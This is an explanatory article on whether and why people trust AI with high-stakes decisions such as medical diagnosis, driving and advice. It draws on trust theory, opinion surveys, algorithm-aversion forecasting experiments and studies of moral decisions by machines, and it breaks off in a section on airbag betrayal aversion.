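# Trusting AI with high-stakes decisions in medicine, driving and advice

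## What it means to trust a machine, and how uneasy people are

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on software for judgements and actions that used to come from people, when a mistake could hurt them. Software now reads medical scans, drives taxis and answers questions about money and health. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers study how people respond to such software, drawing many of their ideas from older work on trust between colleagues and on autopilots and other automation. Many people are uneasy about leaving such decisions to a machine, sometimes even when it does the job as well as a person would. Researchers disagree about what this unease consists of and how much of it is reasonable.

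A patient has a shadow on a chest scan, which either a doctor or a program could read. Each gets five readings in a hundred wrong. She would reasonably want to know more than the error rate before choosing between them, and her questions would differ for each. She might ask where the doctor trained, whether he would admit to being unsure, and whether he earns more by ordering further tests. She has met doctors before and can guess some of the answers from his manner. She might ask whether the patients in the program's trials were like her, and what kinds of mistakes it makes, because two readers with the same error rate can differ in how often they miss cancers or raise false alarms. She would also want to know who sells the program and who answers for a wrong reading. She might even wonder whether the program means her well, though it is not clear that this question has an answer.

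### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use the word "trust" for several different things. Psychologists mostly start from a definition by the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, whose paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) dealt with trust between people at work. The paper defines trust as a person's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because she expects that party to do something important to her. This willingness holds whether or not the trusting person can monitor or control the other, though a patient who could check every reading herself would not need to trust anybody.

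Reliance involves less than trust. A person who relies on a lift acts on the expectation that it will work, without any belief about its motives. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a person or machine that make trust warranted. A doctor or a program can have these qualities without anyone noticing, or be popular without them. Trusting behaviour is what people do, such as accepting the diagnosis, getting into the car or following the advice, rather than what they tell a pollster.

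People's stated trust in AI does not always match how they use it, according to a review of the psychological research, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). Some people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because the risk looks high. Others call AI untrustworthy but then revise their own judgements to fit its advice. The reviewers therefore warn policymakers not to treat wide use of AI as a sign that the public trusts it.

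The ways researchers measure trust add to the confusion. Many questionnaires mix questions like "Do you trust ChatGPT?" with questions like "Is ChatGPT reliable?", so one score combines an attitude with an estimate of quality. Some researchers have borrowed the trust game from economics, in which one player sends money to a second, who decides how much to send back. They replace the second player with a program and treat the amount the first player sends as a measure of trust. But a program has no use for money, at least not in the way a person does, and Everett and colleagues see this as a reason to be cautious about applying such methods to machines.

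The difference between being trustworthy and being trusted also limits what engineers can do. They can make a program safer, but they cannot ensure that people will trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, and those cues are often limited. For example, the studies that Everett and colleagues cite give mixed answers on whether people trust a program more when explanations let them inspect how it works, even though this ought to make it easier to trust.

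### Competence, good intent and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also identified three qualities that people look for in someone before making themselves vulnerable to that person. Competence, which they called "ability", is skill in a particular domain; a good heart surgeon may be a poor driver. Good intent, which they called "benevolence", means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any personal gain. Integrity means keeping to rules that the trusting person finds acceptable, above all honesty.

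In their model, a person's trust in another depends on how she judges the other on these three qualities and on how ready she is to trust people in general. Whether she acts on that trust depends on how risky the situation looks to her. She then updates her view of the other based on the result, so her trust grows or shrinks with experience. The model is useful because the three qualities can vary separately. For example, a doctor may be skilled but greedy, or kind but out of date.

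Lee and See, both engineers at the University of Iowa, adapted the scheme to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). People who work with complex automation cannot fully understand it, especially when something unexpected happens, and Lee and See argued that in those conditions trust guides whether people rely on it. They kept three headings and changed what each one covers.

| In a person | In automation | What the patient asks about the doctor | What she asks about the program |
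|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Performance | Does he read scans accurately? | How often has it been right, on patients like her? |
| Integrity | Process | Is he honest, and does he follow rules she accepts? | Does its way of working suit the task, and can anyone tell? |
| Good intent | Purpose | Is he acting for her sake? | What did its makers build it to do, and is the hospital using it for that? |

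The last row has changed more than the first. A machine that reads scans can be accurate in much the same sense as a doctor. But purpose, in Lee and See's scheme, concerns the designers' reasons for building the machine, so any goodwill belongs to people the patient will never meet. Later questionnaires have weakened the idea further. Everett and colleagues note that one widely cited scale measures purpose by asking whether developers programmed the system for a specific task, which can be true even if the developers had bad intentions.

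Lee and See wanted people's trust in a machine to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, rather than simply higher. They call it misuse when people rely on automation where its assumptions no longer hold, and disuse when people reject capabilities it really has. A patient who accepts a wrong reading and a patient who rejects a correct one may both come to harm. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific to each function of a system, so a program that reads chest scans well and skin photographs badly deserves trust only for the scans. All this assumes that somebody has measured how well the machine does the task. Most people who type their symptoms into a chatbot have no such measurement, unlike the patient with the five-in-a-hundred figure.

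The moral side of trust comes from a theory about colleagues, but it appears to matter for machines too. In much of the older research on automation, performance seems to be the stronger driver of trust, and trust drops quickly when people watch a machine fail at something easy. Everett and colleagues argue that this emphasis on performance fitted early systems with narrow functions but fits current ones less well. They point to autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers but which people still distrust and disapprove of, largely because they see them as less moral. A pooled analysis of earlier studies also found that trust in AI is influenced both by performance and by whether people perceive the AI as benevolent and rule-following. The relative strength of the two influences is less settled, partly because so many of the questionnaires combine them.

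### Whether anyone can trust a program

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines at all. They draw on Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguished trust from reliance by noting that people feel betrayed when their trust fails but only disappointed when their reliance does. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them.

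If trust depends on the other's goodwill, or on the other's response to a commitment, then only something with a will can be trusted. Programs have no such motives, so on this argument people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues quote two blunt versions of this claim, that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense" and that "people trust people, not technology". Part of the worry is that if everyone calls a program trustworthy, people may hold it responsible for its failures instead of the company that built it, even though a program cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

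Everett and his co-authors accept that the philosophers may be right about what AI is, but answer that how people treat it is a separate question. The evidence is that people do apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In a 2026 preprint, Landes, Claessens and Everett (two of whom also wrote the review) report that people think AI can have good intentions. Their participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five.

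The comparison with the moon is weaker than it looks, because neither the moon nor the number five does anything for anybody. Car brakes are a closer comparison, since people also say they trust them but hardly anyone attributes goodwill to them. The finding that people credit AI with good intentions is more telling, because a patient who does so may well feel betrayed when the program fails her, whether or not a philosopher thinks she is entitled to feel that way. An experimenter can then measure Baier's distinction.

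The philosophers' argument still matters somewhat in practice. If the program has no goodwill, the patient can ask instead about the intent of the company that built it and the hospital that bought it, since both can care about her or fail to.

### How uneasy people are

Opinion surveys measure attitudes rather than trusting behaviour, and some of the best known have no question about trust in AI itself. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Its main question was about the impact of AI over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% equal amounts of both. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. Most thought AI was advancing too quickly (63%) and would make their personal information less secure (71%), and 59% had little or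 no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly.

This unease is about AI in general, and a woman who expects AI to leak her data could still welcome a program that reads her scan. Uneasy people also use AI. In Pew's survey, 49% of respondents used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. Younger Americans use AI more than older Americans but don't view it more favorably. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. One in five of Pew's respondents had asked a chatbot for medical advice, the same share that Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March.

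A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,500 US adults, conducted from 16 to 19 March 2026, asked which tasks people would be comfortable having AI do for them. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that they were comfortable with impersonal or boring jobs such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age. CBS's analysts described the tasks that made people less comfortable as having a more immediate and consequential effect on the person. This roughly fits the definition of trust, since those tasks leave people vulnerable.

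The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It was partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Participants were asked, "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?" The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on a system's output and to share information with it. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The share who were willing was 57% in countries with emerging economies and 39% in those with advanced economies. It was 79% in Nigeria and 25% in Finland.

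Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether people considered AI systems themselves trustworthy. On technical ability, such as giving accurate output and a helpful service, 65% rated them as trustworthy, compared with 52% on safe and ethical use. Ability was rated higher across countries. A YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, found larger gaps. Asked "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to…?", 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. These gaps may reflect more than doubt about intent, because safety depends partly on competence, and making ethical decisions is a different and arguably harder job than supplying facts.

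### Which system, for what

The CBS poll and the global survey seem to conflict on medical AI, probably because of how their questions were worded. Americans put diagnosis among the things they would rather not leave to AI, while people around the world trusted AI in healthcare more than any other kind in the survey. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of four descriptions of AI. Willingness to trust was 52% for healthcare AI, 44% for generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request), 42% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 45% for AI systems in general. Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries. But respondents assigned to healthcare AI read that doctors use it to inform their decisions, so they were judging a tool for doctors, while people in the CBS poll were judging AI that makes the diagnosis.

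Small changes in how a result is reported can matter as much as changes in the question. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne's press release for the same survey, states that more than half of people globally "are unwilling to trust AI". In the survey itself, 35% were unwilling, and the total passes half only when the 19% who said they were neither willing nor unwilling are added.

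A question that only says "AI" also leaves each respondent to decide what the term refers to, so an average of the answers combines views of different technologies. For the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people which technology first came to mind. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, including "The Terminator".

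Everett and colleagues would replace "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?", and they have evidence that people's reasons for trusting AI, as well as how much they trust it, vary by system. In a pooled analysis of five categories of AI, performance predicted trust in every category, but it mattered relatively more for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. A preprint that compared 20 systems found that performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. If that holds up, no single remedy will ease people's concerns about every system. Publishing better accuracy figures might be enough for a route planner but fail to address people's objections to a weapon.

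Trust also varies between people and with what they want from the machine. Some people, for instance, trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. National comparisons need particular care. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, but in Gillespie's survey Spain was among the most trusting of the advanced economies. Both results can be correct, since the systems, samples and scales differed, but Spain's place in either list is weak evidence of how trusting its people are.

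The mention of AI sometimes seems enough to lower trust. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports an experiment in which 744 US adults read newspaper excerpts about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships, while 747 others read about advances without AI in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was widest in relationships and narrowest in medicine, where a lack of excitement explained it more than fear did. But the excerpts were not closely matched. In linguistics, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn a language, so readers may have been reacting to more than the presence of AI.

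None of these surveys recreates the patient's situation, because none tells people that the machine is as good as the doctor. Respondents have to guess how good it is, and many guess low. YouGov asked how AI's current abilities compare with those of professionals in each job. For diagnosing medical conditions, 38% said AI was worse, 22% better and 21% about equal. For driving cars, 54% said worse and 14% better, while for translating languages 47% said better. Someone who prefers the doctor because she thinks the program misreads more scans has no special aversion to machines. Her view of the program's accuracy may be out of date or correct. To find out whether people stay uneasy when a machine performs at least as well as a person, an experimenter has to fix the machine's accuracy and let people see it.

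## Forecasting experiments: why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical model make predictions and then bet money on it or against it. The model was a formula that turns a handful of facts into a prediction, far simpler than most of what people now call AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that such algorithms did better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour put the algorithms' average advantage at 10%. Yet many professionals kept using their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that is at least as good.

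### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then predicted how successful the student had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

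The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its misses. A third group saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all 10 forecasts in a paid round. They made their own 10 forecasts and earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

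The model forecast more accurately than people did, though neither did well. In the paid round, people's forecasts were off by an average of 26.6 percentiles and the model's by 22.1. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

A later experiment, with 1,036 people recruited online, used a task in which the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants predicted how each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They earned $1 for an exact answer and 15 cents less for each rank they were off. Their predictions were off by 8.3 ranks on average, and the model's by 4.3.

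The table gives the share of each group that bet on the model. The counts come from two reanalyses of the researchers' public data. Collins's *An example data analysis* covers the student task, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers the airline task.

| What people saw before choosing | Bet on the model, student task | Bet on the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
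| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Most people who had not watched the model forecast were willing to bet on it. Watching it forecast lowered that share by about 40 percentage points in the student task and about 15 in the airline task. The model's advantage was larger in the airline task, where the drop was smaller, but the tasks and the participants also differed.

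Most people who turned away from the model had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better during practice. When the researchers excluded the other 17%, seeing the model still made people less likely to choose it, although in the smaller of two airline experiments the difference could have been due to chance. In another experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Those who had watched the model again chose it less, so pride in one's own judgement is not the whole explanation. But participants bet on the model more readily against a stranger than others had against their own forecasts.

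In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but seeing the larger errors of human forecasters lowered confidence in the humans in only one of them. Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. In the large airline experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, so they would have had good reason to think less of it after seeing it get 6. People got about 2.

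Most participants in that experiment who had seen both forecasters then bet on themselves, which is harder to defend because they were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). They may have expected to improve, since participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. But people's average error in the airline task was 8.3 ranks in both the practice round and the paid one.

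### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same three researchers looked for a remedy in a follow-up, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018). Participants again chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, but some were allowed to modify the algorithm's forecasts. Those participants chose the algorithm considerably more often and performed better as a result. This held even when the researchers tightly restricted the changes.

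How much people were allowed to change the algorithm's forecasts made little difference to whether they chose to use it. A wish to guard against gross errors doesn't easily explain this, because a slight change can't correct a wildly wrong forecast. People seem to have valued having a say. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the algorithm superior, and more likely to choose it for later forecasts. Allowing small changes was worthwhile in this case, since the resulting forecasts stay close to the model's.

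Other remedies are harder to judge. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. They recommend further tests of approaches such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. But this would presumably reduce aversion to a bad algorithm just as well, and Lee and See wanted trust to match what a machine can do.

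### Why a worse forecaster can be more appealing

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine experiments with 4,820 participants and found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. People will therefore accept a larger average error in exchange for more answers that are nearly perfect, which could explain why they reject algorithms even if they don't dislike machines.

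Suppose an algorithm and a person each predict the temperature on five days, and each error causes disappointment equal to the square root of its size in degrees. The errors below are invented.

| Day | Algorithm's error | Disappointment | Person's error | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
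| Average | 4 | 2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The person is further off on average and badly wrong on two days, but causes less disappointment. Statisticians often square each error instead, which makes large misses count for much more. The person's five squared errors add up to 338 and the algorithm's to 80.

Diminishing sensitivity matters most where outcomes are hard to predict. If chance plays a large part, even the best possible algorithm will rarely be exactly right, and neither will any human forecaster. Yet in the experiments, people became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty rose. Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, reports in *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* that this happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm did better on average. They thought their own predictions had a better chance of being perfect. Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that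 people may reject even the best possible algorithm in fields like medicine and investing. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes their warning that waiting for better technology will therefore not be enough.

Part of the problem may be that model builders and users want different things. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and 5 as the most common result. Predicting 3.2 minimises squared error, even though that number can never come up, while predicting 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right. Across 16 studies, participants tended to predict the most likely outcome, and they preferred models built with diminishing sensitivity to error.

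Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. If an office sweepstake pays only for the exact score, a near miss wins nothing, so it makes sense to care only about being exactly right. With many drugs, a slightly wrong dose may do no harm while a very wrong one can kill, so a patient would be foolish to accept a few terrible doses in return for several perfect ones.

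The theory that people reject algorithms because they want near-perfect answers does not explain the 2015 results very well. The student task paid only for forecasts that came close, regardless of how large the other misses were, and the model still earned more. In the airline task, all four groups thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. Even among people who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Losing faith after seeing errors therefore looks like a separate reason for rejecting an algorithm.

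### Experiments in which people preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea of algorithm aversion to stories about experts in the 1950s who could not believe that a simple formula would outperform them. These stories became received wisdom decades before anyone tested the idea. The tests gave mixed results. People relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, but those are matters of taste.

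In their own experiments, Logg and her co-authors mostly asked people to make a numerical estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved, using a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

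Suppose a woman guesses that a house will sell for $300,000, then sees an algorithm's estimate of $400,000 and changes hers to $340,000. She has moved $40,000 of the $100,000 between her guess and the algorithm's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If she had been told that the $400,000 estimate came from another person and had moved only to $320,000, her weight would have been 0.2. The difference between the two weights shows algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm.

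Logg and colleagues found that people generally gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. Researchers who were asked to predict this result expected the opposite. But people also gave too little weight to advice in general. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to move about halfway from one's own estimate to the other. The woman in the example would therefore be giving too little weight to the algorithm's advice, though still more than she gives to other people's.

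Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting expertise relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is a little worrying for patients, because the person deciding whether to use a program's reading of a scan will usually be an expert.

The two lines of research conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiments, most people who had not watched the model chose it, and Logg and her co-authors found something similar among people who had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. The designs also differed, because the 2015 participants had to use the model for all of their forecasts or none, while Logg's participants could move, for example, 40% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. This let them use the algorithm while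 keeping some control, much like the people in the 2018 follow-up.

### What the pooled studies add

A single experiment can show that people avoid one algorithm at one task. To find out where they do so more generally, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, people prefer a human. (Here "appreciation" covers any preference for AI over humans, and not only the weight that people give to advice.)

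The researchers report the size of these preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27, in favour of AI. Elsewhere it was −0.50, in favour of humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 64% of the time, which is a real preference but far from a general refusal to use AI.

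People tended to resist even relatively capable AI when a task called for personal treatment. Qin and colleagues found this effect (d = −0.36) in one version of their analysis, which split the tasks at the middle of each scale. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, Qin's co-author, attributes the resistance to a feeling that AI cannot grasp what is particular to a person's situation, a worry that other researchers call uniqueness neglect.

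This framework sorts tasks better than it predicts the result of any one study. Even for relatively capable AI doing impersonal tasks, the average d in that version was 0.20, and 80% of new studies were expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find mild aversion. The ratings of capability and personal treatment came from a group of coders, as MIT Sloan explains, rather than from the experiments' participants.

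The framework also leaves some of the 2015 results unexplained. Watching a model predict airline traffic does not make the task more personal. Seeing the model err could make it look less capable, which would fit the framework, but many participants bet on themselves even though they still had more confidence in the model.

Two other analyses suggest that resistance is small and falling. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was d = −0.21. Responses grew less negative over time, especially judgements of AI's competence, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also report a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

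These analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used three separate sets of data. They also disagree on some details. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. The choice of studies and comparisons could explain this difference, but neither result alone is a sound basis for advising a hospital on whether to give its diagnostic program a physical body.

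Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They found smaller effects in experiments that more closely resembled situations outside the laboratory. A typical laboratory question might ask someone to imagine a diagnosis from "an AI" or from a doctor, with no record for either and nothing at stake. The answer may reflect little more than the person's associations with the term "AI". This criticism applies less to the 2015 experiments, where people gave up real money, although ranking states by airline traffic is still an artificial task.

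The decline over time could have several causes. AI has improved, people have used it more, and researchers have changed the tasks they study. An average near zero can hide strong preferences in both directions. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management, so the overall trend doesn't show that people accept driverless taxis.

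### When avoiding an algorithm is a mistake

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish strict aversion from softer forms. In the strict form, people prefer humans even though algorithms generally do better. In the softer forms, people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. The softer forms are often reasonable, but the strict form is usually an error, at least when someone has tested both the human and the algorithm on the task at hand, using a measure that captures what matters.

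A single mistake should lower someone's confidence in a program more when they don't already know its error rate. Suppose a patient thinks a new program for reading scans is equally likely to be a good one, wrong 5% of the time, or a bad one, wrong 40% of the time. She then sees it misread a scan. A bad program is eight times as likely as a good one to make that mistake, so she should now think there is an 89% chance that the program is bad. If she already knew from thousands of cases that its error rate was 5%, the same mistake should hardly change her mind. People usually have a better idea of how often doctors are wrong than of how often a new program is, so it can be sensible to lose more confidence in the program after an identical error.

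But the patient should regain confidence as the program gets more scans right. If it reads the next ten correctly, the chance that it is a bad program falls to about 7%. Someone who still refuses to use it because of the one error is no longer responding to the evidence. Many of the 2015 participants also had better evidence than a single error, because they had watched both forecasters on the same 15 applicants. Fifteen cases are not many, particularly when the model's lead was small, but for most of these participants the results favoured the model.

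People also make the mistake of judging an algorithm against a target instead of against the human alternative. Chicago Booth's *Why we prefer human judgment* describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They stayed with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking only whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. A target makes sense when nobody has to act yet, for instance when a doctor can order another test instead of relying on a doubtful reading. When someone has to decide now, rejecting the algorithm means accepting a person's errors, which in the airline task were almost twice as large as the algorithm's.

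## Experiments on moral decisions and betrayal: does good intent count as much as competence?

The forecasting experiments mostly tested trust in a machine's competence, because intent isn't a concern when a formula predicts airline traffic. People may want more than accuracy from whoever decides to operate on a child or release a prisoner. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies on how people react when machines make such decisions.

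### Surgery, parole and missile strikes

In most of the studies, adults in the US and Canada read online about a decision that either a person or a machine had to make. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that person or machine to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined the ratings into a score for how permissible participants found it for the person or machine to decide.

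In one story, a car hits a child named Jason and damages his spinal cord, probably paralysing him for life. A new operation could repair the damage but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Some participants read that a Dr Jones decided to operate, and others that a computer system called HealthComp did. Jason died in one study and recovered in another.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides | Gap |
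|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Missile strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Missile strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

The smallest gap was 0.62 standard deviations, larger than the average preference for humans in Qin and colleagues' pooled analysis (0.50). A gap remained even when outcomes were good. A successful missile strike raised the scores of both the officer and the computer but did not reliably change the gap between them. The doctor who lost his patient scored slightly higher than the machine that saved the patient, although the two scores come from separate studies with somewhat different wording.

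But one good outcome is weak evidence of competence. The operation was always likely to leave Jason alive, so participants could think that HealthComp got lucky and would decide badly next time. The last of the nine studies addressed this by stating success rates. When Dr Jones and HealthComp both had a rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp to make the decision. This is close to the choice facing the patient whose doctor and program misread the same number of scans. But when two options are equal, even a very slight preference for humans is enough to determine the choice, so the 7% doesn't measure how strong that preference was.

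The other half of the participants read that HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and Dr Jones 75%. Their choices give a better idea of how strong the preference for a human is. In this group, 72% chose HealthComp, but more than a quarter would not give up having a human decide, even for 20 more successes in every hundred cases.

That result depended on seeing the two side by side. In another version, participants read that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time, then rated either Dr Jones or HealthComp alone. Raising the decider's success rate from 75% to 95% made no reliable difference to how permissible participants found it for that decider to make the decision. HealthComp at 95% scored 2.63 and Dr Jones at 75% scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. A hospital that publishes a high accuracy figure for a program may therefore change few minds unless patients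 are choosing between the program and a doctor.

People objected much less to a machine that only gave advice. Bigman and Gray offered 100 participants three ways of deciding about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. So 96 wanted the doctor to make the final decision, but most of those wanted the doctor to get the program's recommendation first.

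### What the machine seems to lack

Bigman and Gray proposed that people think moral decisions require a full human mind, one that can both think and feel. Their participants rated the parole computer as having some ability to think and plan (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee) but almost no ability to feel emotions such as fear, guilt or compassion (1.20 compared with 3.70). In five of the studies, a statistical analysis linked these ratings to the permissibility gap, and in some, the ratings accounted for nearly all of the gap.

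The perceived ability to feel accounted for more of the gap in the stories about missile strikes and the failed operation, while the perceived ability to think accounted for more of it in the parole story. In the story about the successful operation, only the link with thinking was reliable. The analysis cannot establish cause and effect, because someone who already dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason.

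These ratings are only indirect evidence about good intent. Thinking and planning are closer to competence, while feeling is closer to good intent, since a machine without compassion cannot act out of it. But nobody asked participants whether HealthComp wanted Jason to get well. To supply the missing feeling, researchers had some participants hear HealthComp speak in an expressive voice and say it could experience emotions, while others heard a flat voice deny having any. The expressive voice raised ratings of its ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but did not make its decision reliably more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel may also unnerve people, which would cancel out the benefit.

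People may also distrust a machine because of the kind of moral reasoning they expect from it. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People distrusted advisers who reasoned in a utilitarian way, which means judging actions by their total consequences, even if that requires harming one person to help several others. They also expected AI advisers to reason this way more than they expected human advisers to. In the three-part model, this worry is closer to integrity than to competence, because it concerns which rules the adviser follows.

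Being moral in general is also different from being on someone's side. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people will choose a less moral partner when it suits them, for instance when picking a defence lawyer, and that they trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. A car that always minimised total deaths might be considered moral and still seem to lack goodwill towards its passenger.

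Another limit of the nine studies is that all the decisions were about life, death or liberty. Bigman and Gray did not compare them with routine decisions, so the aversion they measured may not be specific to morality. However, Everett and colleagues cite other studies in which people objected more to machines making moral decisions than to machines making other kinds. The participants also had nothing at stake themselves, because they were judging what should be permitted in someone else's hospital.

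### The airbag that might kill its owner

Betrayal aversion means disliking harm from a trusted protector more than equal harm from another source. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied it in 2003 by asking people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the choice. The risks below are for a driver in a serious accident, and the cars' names are added here for clarity.

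| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the crash | 2% | 1% |
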